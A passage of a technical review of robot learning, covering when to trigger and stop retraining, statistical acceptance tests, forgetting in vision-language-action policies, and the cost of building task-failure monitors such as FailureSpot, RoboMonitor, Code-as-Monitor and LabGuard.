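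In a simulated test with ten tasks, raising *γ* from 0 to 20 cut the number of adapters from 60 to 16. The success rate on new tasks fell slightly, and forgetting stayed close to zero. CLARE adds adapters to every layer for the first task and at least one for each later task. With six expandable layers, that makes at least 15 adapters at any threshold, so the novelty scores account for only one of the 16 at *γ* = 20.

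Römer and colleagues measure forgetting as the drop in success rate on a task from just after the policy learned it to after each later task. They average these drops for each task, and then average over the tasks. In their trial on a real arm, CLARE succeeded in 100% of attempts at putting a bowl on a plate just after learning it, and in 80%, 80%, 90% and 90% after each of the four later tasks, an average drop of 15 percentage points. Stacking bowls improved by an average of 7 points, lifting a coffee pot improved by 20, and closing a drawer stayed the same. The overall result is −2.9, so the arm got slightly better at old tasks on average, even though it got worse at the first one. Each success rate comes from only ten attempts, so changes of 10 or 20 points may be chance.

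The table compares CLARE with ordinary retraining and with experience replay, which mixes stored data from old tasks into the training for each new one. "New tasks" is the average success rate just after learning, in per cent.

| Method | New tasks, simulated | Forgetting, simulated | New tasks, real arm | Forgetting, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 76.1 | 74.7 | 68.0 | 80.0 |
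| Experience replay | 76.6 | 22.7 | 60.0 | 17.1 |
| CLARE | 75.0 | 1.9 | 62.0 | −2.9 |

CLARE, experience replay and ordinary retraining all learned new tasks about equally well, but ordinary retraining lost nearly everything it had learned earlier. After learning the fifth task on the real arm, CLARE succeeded in 64% of attempts across all five, compared with 40% for experience replay. Each new task increased memory use by only about 2%.

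These results are good evidence for using separate adapters but poor evidence for the rule that adds them. Römer and colleagues set the threshold *γ* by hand, at 2.5 in simulation and at 0 on the real arm, and they describe 0 as adding an adapter to every layer for each task. The simulated results in the table are identical to those from a test with *γ* = 0. In another test, the choice of which layers to expand made a much larger difference than the threshold. The rule also determines only how much to add to the network. People decide when the robot learns, because they choose each new task and supply 50 demonstrations of it in simulation.

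### Adapting without a trigger

Other researchers think a robot should adapt all the time, so that nobody has to decide when it should start. The best-known example is Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Ashish Kumar and colleagues introduced for four-legged robots in 2021. In simulation, they gave a walking policy a short summary of conditions such as the friction of the ground and the load on the robot's back. A second network then learned to estimate this summary from the robot's recent movements and commands. On the real robot, this network updates its estimate several times a second, so if the feet begin to slip, the robot changes its gait within a fraction of a second. Researchers later extended the method to two-legged robots and to robot hands that turn objects.

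Such a robot adapts without changing its networks, so it can't forget anything or start re-learning because of a false alarm. A passing disturbance does little harm, because the estimate returns to normal afterwards. For a robot that walks from a path onto wet leaves and back, this is clearly better than waiting two minutes and learning a new model. But the estimate is reliable only in conditions like those in the simulator. An estimator would have had no examples from which to learn the right response to Dai and colleagues' oily sheet.

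Other robots adapt continuously by changing their models or policies. Adaptive control, an older branch of engineering, updates a model of the machine after every measurement. Schlüter and colleagues accept that this can be fast and flexible but warn that the updates can go badly wrong when the machine is standing still. A robot that isn't moving learns nothing about how it responds to commands, so many models fit its data equally well. Noise can then make the model less accurate, and the error appears only when the robot starts to move again. Separate learning experiments avoid this because they make the robot move in ways that reveal how it responds.

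Anderson and colleagues raise two further objections. A long run of unusual cases can slowly shift a learning system's baseline for what is normal, and a policy that keeps exploring will sometimes take a dangerous action. But in their own experiment, ordinary Q-learning with no trigger performed nearly as well on average as the best trigger.

A robot that adapts continuously may still need a trigger. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a VLA that looks up similar demonstrations while it works and uses them to guide its movements. This works in a new situation only if the stored demonstrations are relevant enough, so the VLA still has to decide when to ask an expert. A learned predictor of uncertainty balanced task success and requests for help better than either the visual distance to the stored demonstrations or the spread of the policy's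 proposed actions.

The choice therefore depends mostly on whether the change is within the range the designers prepared for. Friction, load and wear constantly vary within known limits, and a policy can learn in advance to adjust to them. A new task, a new tool or a surface beyond those limits requires new data, and collecting it takes enough time and effort to justify a trigger. The two approaches also work together. If a walking robot's estimate of friction stays at the lowest value in its training range for several minutes, and its sensor readings are consistent, the engineer has good reason to retrain it on slippery ground.

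## Deciding when to stop learning

A robot that has started relearning also needs a rule for stopping. It may have learned enough, in which case further training wastes time and can damage other skills. Training may have become unstable, so that each update makes the policy worse. Or the data may have become unreliable, for example because a faulty sensor is producing false rewards.

When the robot has learned enough, the engineer can freeze the policy and test it. If training is unstable, the engineer may be able to recover it by making the updates smaller or returning to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy). If the data are bad, even stable training teaches the robot the wrong thing, so the engineer has to repair the source and discard the data and every update that used them.

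Deciding when to stop updating a new policy is separate from deciding whether it should control the robot. It is safest to train a copy while the current policy keeps working, and to let the copy take over only after it passes a test. Real-DRL instead lets the policy change while it controls the robot, and relies on the trusted controller to prevent accidents. This protects against falls and collisions, but not against learning a safe policy that fails at its task.

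### Rules set by hand

The simplest rule is a fixed budget, such as the preset number of retraining rounds in EqC. It guarantees that training ends, but it doesn't depend on how hard the task is. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, compared two checkpoints from one training run of a two-armed robot that folds a towel. After 10,000 training steps, the robot succeeded in 56% of 50 attempts. After 70,000 more steps, it succeeded in 92%, so a budget of 10,000 steps would have ended the training too early.

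Another common rule stops training when the average reward levels off. But learning can stall and then resume, and an exploring learner may receive little reward for a long time before it improves, as in Anderson and colleagues' grid world. The rule also depends on the rewards being correct.

An engineer may prefer to count successes, for example by ending learning after five in a row. This is a weak test if the robot keeps trying until it passes. A policy that succeeds 70% of the time has only a 17% chance of succeeding in all of the next five attempts, but on average it needs only about 17 attempts to achieve five successes in a row.

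When a policy learns from demonstrations, engineers often watch its validation error, the average difference between its actions and those in demonstrations it was not trained on. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) shows that this can mislead because averaging hides one large error among many good steps. A small error at every step may be harmless because the robot corrects it, but one large error, such as dropping a cup out of reach, ends the task.

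Their alternative score also uses recorded successful runs, but treats errors differently:

1. For each moment of a recorded run, the software finds similar moments in the other recordings and measures how much the actions differ. This sets a tolerance, which is usually tight when the robot is placing an object and loose when it is moving through empty space.
2. An action within the tolerance scores 1. The score falls towards 0 as the action moves further outside.
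3. The software multiplies the scores together as the run proceeds, then averages this running product over the whole run.

Suppose a run has 100 steps and the policy scores 1 on all of them except step 20, where it scores 0.2. The ordinary average is 0.99. The running product is 1 for the first 19 steps and 0.2 for the other 81, which gives an average of 0.35. If the same error came at step 90, the average would be 0.91, because most of the run would already have gone well.

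Kim and colleagues tested the score on eight simulated tasks, with ten training runs per task and 12 checkpoints per run. They ran each checkpoint 200 times to find out which performed best. The table shows how often each rule's top choices included the best checkpoint.

| Rule | First choice | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 44% | 75% | 95% |
| Validation loss (the training objective) | 31% | 59% | 75% |
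| Validation error in the actions | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| Random choice | 8% | 25% | 42% |

The ordinary action error did worse than chance. On a real arm, with 1,800 test runs in total, both validation measures ranked a smaller policy's checkpoints roughly in reverse order. Both ranked the checkpoints of the VLA π0.5 better, though still not as well as RACE did.

RACE's first choice was wrong more than half the time, so it is more useful for drawing up a shortlist than for choosing a single checkpoint. Its score ranks checkpoints but doesn't estimate how often any of them will succeed, so it can't show that the top-ranked one is good enough. It also needs data that the engineer might rather use for training. On the real arm, each task had 20 demonstrations for training and 30 for choosing the checkpoint.

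### Judging whether the robot has seen enough

In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) estimate how good the policy is. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's demonstrations to infer the reward function (the goals and penalties) that would explain them. A few demonstrations usually fit many reward functions. For example, a person who drives a robot around a patch of gravel may want to avoid gravel, or may just be taking the shortest route.

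The Bayesian version keeps a probability distribution over all these explanations. After each demonstration, the method draws a large sample of reward functions from the distribution and asks how well the robot's current policy would do under each one. It measures the shortfall as

regret = (best possible value − robot's value) / (best possible value − value of random actions).

If the best policy would earn 100, random actions 20 and the robot 84, the regret is (100 − 84)/(100 − 20), or 0.2. The robot stops asking for demonstrations when it is 95% confident that its regret is below a limit chosen by the user. With 1,000 sampled reward functions, the method sorts the 1,000 regrets and checks whether the 961st smallest is below the limit, using the 961st rather than the 950th to allow for sampling error.

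Trinh and colleagues compared this criterion with two simpler ones in four simulated settings: a grid world, a driving task, a moon landing and a robot avoiding lava. Under one, the learner stopped when its policy had not changed over several demonstrations. Under the other, it held back some of the demonstrations and stopped when its policy matched all of those held back.

In the grid world and the driving task, the Bayesian criterion had an F1 score near 1.00, so it almost always stopped when the regret was below the limit and not before. It needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than checking against the held-back set. Waiting for the policy to stop changing needed slightly fewer than the Bayesian criterion, but this rule was often wrong, because several similar demonstrations in a row can leave a bad policy unchanged.

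They also asked 11 people to teach a simulated robot through a web page. The table gives the share of possible situations that people had to demonstrate and their average rating, out of 5, of the resulting policy.

| Rule | Grid world | Rating | Driving | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian criterion | 22% | 4.3 | 25% | 4.2 |
| Policy stopped changing | 45% | 3.5 | 69% | 3.0 |
| Held-back demonstrations | 64% | 4.0 | 60% | 4.0 |

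The savings were statistically significant, but the differences in rating were not. The method tolerated the participants' mistakes, which occurred in 14% of their grid-world demonstrations and 8% of their driving demonstrations. In a separate simulation, it wrongly signalled that it had enough demonstrations in fewer than 5% of cases until about a fifth of the demonstrations were bad.

The same calculation can be used with a different target, such as 95% confidence that the new policy is at least 20% better than an existing safe one. This suits a robot that already has a trusted behaviour to fall back on.

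The method has only worked on small problems so far. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the engineer has listed. If the user cares about noise but the engineer has not listed it, the robot can become confident that it has learned enough while it is still too loud. The method also has to find the best policy for every sampled reward function after every demonstration, which is feasible in a grid world but would be far too slow for a VLA that takes hours to train.

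### Slowing down when learning becomes unstable

In reinforcement learning, a policy can improve for a long time and then suddenly collapse. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, try to prevent this by monitoring training. The "self-doubt" in the title is a number between 0 and 1, which they call trust, that controls the size of the updates.

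The signal comes from the learner's own predictions. At every step, the learner predicts how much reward it will collect from then on, and soon afterwards it can compare this with what happened. The variance of recent prediction errors is the instability signal. After each round of training, the method compares the signal with its own moving average:

- if the signal is below the average, trust rises by 0.02, up to a maximum of 1;
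- otherwise, trust falls by 0.05, down to a minimum of 0.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is the normal rate multiplied by a factor that depends on trust. When trust is below a set minimum, this factor can't exceed 1, so the method can shrink updates but not enlarge them. Ten unstable rounds lower trust by 0.5, and restoring it takes 25 stable rounds.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. At each step, the reward had a 50% chance of being corrupted by a random number between −10 and 10. They trained each version five times and counted a late failure when the final returns (total rewards) stayed below zero.

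| Version | Average final return | Worst run | Late failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | −6.3 | −15.9 | 4 of 5 |
| Learning rate falls on a schedule | 13.4 | −5.8 | 2 of 5 |
| Learning rate adapts to the gradients | 29.5 | −6.8 | 2 of 5 |
| Trust can only fall | −43.9 | −242.0 | 3 of 5 |
| Trust can fall and recover | 61.6 | −26.3 | 1 of 5 |

Zhang and colleagues report 50% fewer late failures than with the best rival, but that means one failed run instead of two, which could easily be chance. The worst run was also worse than under either of the simpler learning-rate rules. In another comparison with constant noise, the control lowered the average return from 127 to 89 and raised the number of failures from one to two. It helped when the noise grew steadily during training, but again the difference was one failed run in five.

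The amounts by which trust rises and falls also matter. When both were 0.03, the average return dropped to 29.6 and two runs failed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to trust getting stuck near zero. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their update rule, because for the same signal, equal steps of 0.03 would always leave trust at least as high as the recommended steps of 0.02 up and 0.05 down. With the recommended steps, trust falls over time unless the signal is below its average in more than 71% of rounds. People chose both step sizes, the minimum trust and the speed of the moving average, so the method replaces a hand-set stopping time with several hand-set numbers.

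Like the triggers for re-learning, the signal can't identify the cause of a problem, since false rewards and an icy floor both make prediction errors more erratic. And because the method compares the signal with its own recent average, it soon stops detecting corruption that continues at a constant rate. The robot therefore needs separate checks on its sensors. If a check on Thursday finds that a sensor failed on Tuesday, the engineer has to restore Monday's checkpoint, because lowering the learning rate won't undo what the robot has already learned from the bad data.

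### Testing the candidate

None of these criteria shows that the new policy is better than the one already in use. That takes an acceptance test, which can proceed as follows:

1. Freeze the candidate, including the network, the scale that converts its outputs into movements, and the thresholds of its monitor.
2. Choose the tasks, the starting positions, the maximum number of runs and the smallest acceptable result before the first run.
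3. Alternate between the candidate and the current policy under the same conditions, so that a change in the light or a worn gripper affects both.
4. Let the candidate take over only if it does better on the new task and not unacceptably worse on the old ones.
5. Keep the previous version complete and ready to run, and return to it if the candidate does worse in service than it did in the test.

Such tests need more runs than people tend to expect. Suppose that the candidate succeeds in 45 of 50 runs and the current policy in 40 of 50. The difference is 10 percentage points, and its standard error is

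√(0.9 × 0.1/50 + 0.8 × 0.2/50) = 0.071.

The gain is therefore only about 1.4 standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 24. If both policies had a true success rate of 85%, the candidate would still lead by at least this much in about one test in ten. The engineer would need about 200 runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of confirming a true improvement from 80% to 90%.

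Snyder and colleagues compared two published VLAs, Octo and OpenVLA, on the task of putting a carrot on a plate. Octo succeeded in 68 of 100 runs and OpenVLA in 76. None of the statistical tests they tried could establish which was better, and they estimate that a confident answer would need a budget of about 500 runs. An undecided test means that the evidence is too weak to rank the two policies, and one may still be better than the other.

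An engineer who keeps running ten more trials until the candidate is clearly ahead is more likely to accept a candidate that is no better, because each check is another chance for it to be ahead by luck. A test with a 5% error rate has an error rate of about 14% if the engineer applies it at five evenly spaced points and accepts any positive result. Snyder and colleagues confirmed in simulation that a standard test exceeds its error limit when used this way.

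The STEP test lets the engineer check the results after every run. It spreads the permitted risk of a false result over the whole budget of runs in advance. With a 5% error rate and a budget of 500 runs per policy, each run can add at most 0.01 percentage points to that risk. The software works out beforehand which pairs of success counts justify stopping at each point.

For the towel-folding checkpoints, STEP needed between 19 and 23 runs of each policy, depending on the budget, instead of the 50 the team had carried out. In a simulated task where the success rates were 40% and 56%, it needed 131, while a test with no fixed budget, from the same family as Cao and colleagues' betting game, needed 192. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to measures other than success and failure, which can reduce the number of runs further.

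Choosing among many checkpoints misleads in a similar way. If ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 80% and the engineer tests each one 30 times, the highest score will average about 90% by luck alone. The engineer should therefore estimate the chosen checkpoint's success rate from new tests only.

### How much old behaviour to retest

The number of old tasks to retest depends on how easily a policy loses its earlier skills. Two studies seem to disagree about this for VLAs. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) trained π0 and GR00T N1.5 on sequences of ten simulated tasks from LIBERO. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, trained π0.5 on real arms with five one-armed and five two-armed tasks, including stacking bowls,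 hanging up a cup and folding a T-shirt. They found severe forgetting and concluded that simulated tests underestimate it.

The studies mostly agree once their results are split by whether training used experience replay, which reuses stored data from old tasks. The table shows the average drop in performance on earlier tasks, so negative numbers are improvements. Simulation results are in percentage points of success, and real-robot results are in points on a 100-point scale that gives credit for partly completed tasks.

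| Policy and tasks | Loss without replay | Loss with replay |
|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated, different objects | 69.6 | −0.7 |
| π0, simulated, long tasks | 56.2 | −7.0 |
| GR00T, simulated, different objects | 75.2 | 0.4 |
| GR00T, simulated, long tasks | 75.8 | 8.2 |
| π0.5, real, one arm | 81.0 | −1.5 |
| π0.5, real, two arms | 68.6 | −1.9 |

The "surprising resistance" to forgetting therefore refers to training with replay, where the main advantage of a large pretrained policy is that it needs less stored data than a small one. With 2% of the old data, the VLAs in simulation lost 10 to 20 points, while smaller policies trained from scratch lost 40 to 50. On the real one-armed tasks, a store of similar size prevented forgetting altogether, although by the fifth task it held only about two demonstrations of each earlier task.

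Zhu and colleagues fairly criticise the simulated tests. The tasks resemble one another, the VLAs' pretraining data may have included them, and researchers often calculate the scale of the movements in advance from all the tasks, including those the robot hasn't reached yet. But Zhu and colleagues still found almost no forgetting with replay in their own experiment, which used more varied tasks and didn't calculate the scale from future ones.

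Replay has to suit the tasks. The one-armed policy on the real robot lost 21 points when only 5% of its training batches came from old tasks. With half from old tasks, it forgot nothing but learned new tasks less well. In a mixed sequence of all ten tasks, with the replay setting that had worked before, training on one-armed tasks damaged the two-armed skills. Zhu and colleagues reduced the average loss to 2.7 points by replaying old tasks more often and showing two-armed tasks twice as often as one-armed ones.

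Changing the scale of the movements can also affect every skill at once. A VLA outputs numbers between about −1 and 1, and the software converts them into joint movements using the range found in the training data. If an output of 0.5 means 0.05 radians under the old task's range and 0.1 radians under the new one's, the arm will move twice as far as it should on the old task, even if the network has forgotten nothing. A retest should use the complete robot software, because testing the network with the old scale would miss this fault. *FAN* (Hong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of setting the scale on real arms, all with replay. Fixing it permanently from eight calibration runs, recorded before any of the tasks, worked best.

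If the engineer retrains a VLA without replay, they can reasonably assume that most old skills are gone. Ten runs of each old task will show a loss of 60 or 80 points, and there is little reason to test further before retraining with replay.

With replay, the expected loss is small, but the engineer still has to retest the old tasks, because an average loss of 2.7 points over nine tasks could come from a single task that lost 24. Small losses also take many more runs to detect than large ones. If a skill has dropped from 95% to 80%, ten runs will still produce at least eight successes about two times in three. Thirty runs without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the policy fails less than 10% of the time. Testing ten old tasks this way would take 300 runs, or 15 hours at three minutes each.

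A reasonable compromise is to run every old task about ten times to catch a collapse in performance, and to save longer tests for tasks where failure would be serious or where the new training is likely to interfere, such as two-armed tasks after one-armed training. CLARE's separate adapters reduce the risk to old skills, but the robot can still select the wrong one, so each old task needs at least the short test.

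A policy that fails a retest does not always have to be retrained from scratch. In the simulated study, π0 regained its best performance on a forgotten task in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, whereas a small policy usually needed more steps than it had the first time. This retraining used the full set of demonstrations for the old task, so the engineer has to keep them all even if replay uses only a few. The retrained policy is a new candidate, so it has to go through the acceptance test again.

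## What each approach costs when the task changes

A robot that has learned a new task may need a different monitor. Suppose an arm that stacks plates now has to pour tea. Its speed limit can stay the same, because a safe speed depends mainly on the arm and how close people are. But a rule that keeps plates level would stop the arm from tilting the teapot. A threshold calibrated on plate-stacking may be too low for pouring, and a detector trained on dropped plates may miss spilt tea.

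The table shows what people have to supply again for each new task.

| Approach | Expert knowledge | Labelled data | Calibration runs | Computing | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed boundary | New limits, and a new model of the motion if the load or ground changes | None | None, but new measurements of delay and stopping distance if these change | Very little | Takeovers near the limits |
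| Hand-written check | New rules and thresholds | None | Optional, for adjusting thresholds | Very little | Every rule |
| Score with a calibrated threshold | A check that the score suits the task | The outcome of each calibration run | At least 19 successful runs for a 5% false-alarm target | Up to a few hours, if the policy has changed | Misses and false alarms |
| Trained detector | A definition of failure | Runs marked as successes or failures, sometimes with the moment of failure | At least 19 successful runs for a 5% false-alarm target | Minutes to hours of training | Misses and false alarms, on old tasks too |
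| Monitor generated from language | A review of every generated rule | None for a new rule, if the translator is already trained | Optional, for checking tolerances | One or more calls to a large model | Every rule, and a search for missing ones |

A fixed boundary takes almost no work to keep if the new task leaves the machine and its surroundings unchanged. It takes more work when a robot arm has to lift something heavy, because a system like Real-DRL needs equations of motion that include the load. The boundary needs little work partly because it covers so little; for example, an arm can pour tea into the wrong cup without crossing it.

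The other approaches take more work as the number of tasks grows. Kojima and colleagues note that collecting good demonstrations requires intense labour and skilled operators, and that the work increases in proportion to the variety of tasks, objects, surroundings and robots.

Suppose a robot has ten tasks, and an engineer writes four rules for each, with two thresholds per rule. The engineer then has 80 thresholds to set by hand. Calibrating one score instead, on 50 two-minute runs per task, would take 1,000 minutes of robot time, or about 17 hours. That is 12.5 minutes per threshold. If an hour of robot time costs as much as an hour of the engineer's time, setting the thresholds by hand is cheaper only if the engineer can choose and check each one in less than 12.5 minutes on average.

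The 17 hours are also a minimum, because only successful runs count towards calibration. A policy that succeeds half the time would need about 33 hours. Even with calibration, people still have to make other choices. For example, Römer and colleagues set CLARE's threshold for adding adapters by hand, and in Antonante and colleagues' driving comparison, even the learned methods relied on a designer's list of faults and tests.

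These totals are illustrative, not measured. The 2026 studies of monitors that need fewer resources count labels, runs and computing time, so the hours people spent have to be estimated from those counts.

### Training a detector with fewer labels

The easiest label to collect for a run is its outcome, success or failure. But labelling every moment of a failed run as a failure, as SAFE's original training does, gives the detector many mislabelled examples. An arm that drops a pot in its last few seconds may have done everything right until then. Marking the moment when each run went wrong avoids this, but someone has to go through the video frame by frame.

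Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, reduce the number of runs that need such detailed labels:

1. The software computes a rough failure score for every moment from the policy's planned movements. It measures how much successive plans disagree and how large the movements are, and adds a running average of each.
2. A small network learns to predict this score from the policy's internal features. No person has labelled anything yet.
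3. The software finds the runs on which the network is least certain. If *p* is the predicted probability of failure at one moment, the uncertainty is −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 0.5. The software averages this over the run.
4. People mark the moment of failure in the most uncertain runs, and the network trains on those labels.

Ma and colleagues used three simulated tasks for training and seven others for testing, with 50 runs of each. People labelled 15% of the runs in detail, which is about 14 or 23 runs depending on which of the paper's two descriptions is used. The table gives the AUROC for single moments on the seven unseen tasks, using the simpler of two network designs.

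| Training | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough scores only | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Rough scores, then labels for random runs | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Rough scores, then labels for uncertain runs (FailureSpot) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Labels only | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| SAFE | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

With π0 and π0-FAST, at most a couple of dozen well-chosen labels were enough for the detector to beat SAFE on unseen tasks, but they were not enough with OpenVLA. When Ma and colleagues scored whole OpenVLA runs, the detector's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. They suggest this is because OpenVLA plans only one movement at a time, so its plans never overlap and can't be inconsistent in the usual way.

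In the first row, π0's result is much worse than chance, so its rough scores were backwards. The formula gives higher scores to larger movements, but π0 often failed by repeating the same grasp. OpenVLA often failed by stalling, while π0-FAST tended to swing its arm about, which the formula does detect. The rough score is a hand-written rule that suits some policies better than others. A few human labels were enough to correct it for π0.

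The savings apply only to training. To measure how well the detectors worked, Ma and colleagues had to inspect all 1,500 runs frame by frame, 500 for each policy.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use no detailed labels at all. Their detector learns from the outcome of each run, but doesn't assume that every moment of a failed run was bad. Training pairs a failed run with a successful one and compares only the highest score in each. The penalty is

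max(0, margin − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run).

With a margin of 0.5 and highest scores of 0.7 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.2, and training pushes the two scores further apart. A second penalty, applied within each failed run, uses the point where the score rises most sharply as the start of the failure and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it.

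The method located failures well. In simulated runs with OpenVLA, the sharpest rise came on average 42% of the way through a failed run, and the failure began at 40%, according to a language model's analysis of the videos. The table gives the balanced accuracy.

| Policy and tasks | Tasks seen in training | Unseen tasks | Best rival on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
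| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| π0.5, VLABench (simulated) | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| π0.5, real arm, cubes | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

In four of the five settings, moving to new tasks reduced accuracy only slightly. The exception is VLABench, where the detector did barely better on new tasks than a simple measure of distance to stored features. Training took about five minutes on one graphics card, so the computing time is negligible.

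Park and colleagues also set the thresholds from successful runs of the old tasks, so a new task needed no calibration runs. They say this makes the guarantee on false alarms only approximate on new tasks. The accuracies are averages over false-alarm targets of 15%, 20% and 25%, which are high for a robot that calls a person at every alarm.

It is hard to say which of the two methods is better. Both papers tested SAFE with OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, but one reports an AUROC of 0.55 for whole runs of unseen tasks and the other reports a balanced accuracy of 0.78. The gap probably comes from differences in how the two groups split the data and trained the detector. Comparisons within each paper are therefore more reliable than comparisons between the two.

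A third way to reduce labelling is to learn from recordings the company already has. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) started with 25 hours of unlabelled video, robot states and commands from 12 tasks, all collected during policy development. The monitor's networks learned what normally happens when a robot moves by predicting how the scene would look after a given command, and by inferring the command from views before and after it. People then labelled a much smaller set of runs with the phase of the task, any failure and the moment of completion.

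The team compared RoboMonitor with Robometer, which had previously learned to estimate progress from robot videos, and Qwen3-VL, a general model. All three are vision-language models trained on the same labels. The failure columns give the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Model | Phase correct, 52 labelled runs | Phase correct, 100 runs | Failures, 52 runs | Failures, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
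| RoboMonitor | 93.1% | 93.6% | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Robometer | 88.8% | 91.7% | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-VL | 86.8% | 91.2% | 0.46 | 0.61 |

With 13 labelled runs per task, RoboMonitor could identify whether the robot was picking, carrying or placing, and doubling the labels barely improved this. Failure detection improved a great deal with more labels, and with only 52 runs, Robometer did better than RoboMonitor. This is probably because the unlabelled recordings show mostly normal work and few failures.

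On a real two-armed robot that packed reels, RoboMonitor caught 15 of 18 failures in 40 trials and never triggered a recovery by mistake. The robot recovered from 13 of the 15 and completed 35 trials. The unlabelled recordings covered only two of the study's four tasks, but the labelled set covered all four. The results therefore show that RoboMonitor can monitor a new task with few labels, but they don't show whether it needs any.

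Failures on a real robot may also give a detector less to learn from than simulated ones. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) trained monitors on at most 11 real failures of one task and 14 of another, and reached AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.60. With equally few simulated runs, the median AUROC was between 0.86 and 1.00. The difference arose because the real recordings contained less of each failure. A simulated arm kept failing until time ran out, so about 65% of the frames in a failed run came after the failure began. On the real robot, an operator stopped the arm after about two seconds, so only 9% to 14% of the frames did.

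### Generating the rules

Instead of reducing the labels, an engineer can try to reduce the work of writing rules. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Code-as-Monitor*, have a vision-language model, GPT-4o, write a checking program for each step of a task. If the robot has to carry a pan of bread to the stove, the process is as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads the instruction, looks at the scene and lists conditions in words. The bread has to stay in the pan, for example, and the pan has to stay level.
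2. A second model finds the relevant objects in the camera images and reduces them to a few points, lines or surfaces.
3. GPT-4o writes a short program that calculates whether each condition holds. The program might raise an alarm if the pan tilts more than 15° from level.
4. A tracking program follows the points as the robot moves, and the checking program runs on their positions. GPT-4o isn't needed again until the step ends or an alarm sounds.

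A model designed this trigger, but it is otherwise the same as a hand-designed one. An engineer can read the program, find the 15° value and change it.

Zhou and colleagues tested a real arm with a robotic hand on picking up and placing objects while people moved the objects or took them away. With their monitor, the arm succeeded in 95% of 240 trials. With another monitor, which repeatedly queried a vision-language model to check for failures, it succeeded in 74%. The arm's original controller couldn't react to changes and never succeeded.

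These figures don't show how often the generated programs were wrong. Zhou and colleagues decided not to measure that, because the programs run continuously and there is no standard for judging a warning about a failure that hasn't happened yet. Success rates also depend on the controller. In a simulated tea-pouring task, the robot succeeded in 50% of runs without disturbances and in 30% to 40% with them, but either the programs or the controller could have caused the failures.

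In one experiment, success in shelving a book fell from 65% to 40% when GPT-4o saw the scene from one camera instead of two, partly because it mistook surfaces for lines, or lines for points, and wrote its programs based on those mistakes. A person therefore still has to check that the list of conditions is complete, that the program follows the right parts of the right objects, and that its tolerances make sense.

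The system also took a lot of preparation. To train the model that finds the relevant parts of objects, Zhou and colleagues labelled 219,356 images automatically, then checked and corrected the labels by hand. They added 100 recordings for each simulator. They did not have to repeat this work for a new task on the real arm, so the average preparation per task falls as tasks are added.

Many workplaces already have written safety rules. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) translates such rules for laboratory robots into monitors. A language model turns each sentence into six fields: the type of rule, the substances, the actions it applies to, the condition to check, the severity and the response. For example, a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach becomes a check that blocks any pouring, transferring or mixing action if the destination already holds the other substance.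 Ordinary software then runs the check, so no language model is involved while the robot works.

To train and test the translator, Yang and colleagues collected 203 rules and reworded them to make 812 examples. Five people each reviewed every example. If each of these 4,060 reviews took one minute, they would add up to about 68 hours of work. As with Code-as-Monitor, most of this work happens once, before the first task.

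The translations got the condition exactly right only 23.1% of the time on rules from a type of source missing from the training data. A looser measure that compares individual words gave a score of 36.7%, although it can mark a correct condition as wrong if the condition is written differently, such as "80 < temperature" instead of "temperature > 80". The model was better at identifying which actions a rule applied to, with an F1 score of 0.79. Yang and colleagues argue that identifying the actions matters most, because once the right check is active, its built-in logic can often compensate for an imprecise condition.

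They replayed 70 unsafe and 30 safe scenarios in simulation, using rules from the same kinds of source as the training data.

| Source of the monitor's rules | Unsafe scenarios caught, of 70 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No translated rules | 7 | 1 |
| Simple text matching | 34 | 9 |
| LabGuard | 41 | 7 |
| Correct translations | 54 | 4 |

LabGuard missed 29 dangerous scenarios. It missed 16 of them because it had no suitable type of check, such as one for reactions that give off heat. The other 13 were due to errors in the language model's translations. A better language model could fix those 13 at most, and an engineer would have to write new checks for the rest.

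The paper reports that the rate of unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8%. The 39.5% is the rate with monitors that the same language model generated before it was trained for the job, not the rate for a robot without a monitor. In the simulator, the software always has a correct record of what each container holds. In a real laboratory, somebody would have to record this reliably, or the robot would have to recognise a clear liquid by sight.

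Some conditions are easier to show than to describe. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, let the engineer state rules with example images. A pretrained network computes features for each camera image, and similar scenes get similar features. The basic condition is

distance(current image, reference image) ≤ *ε*,

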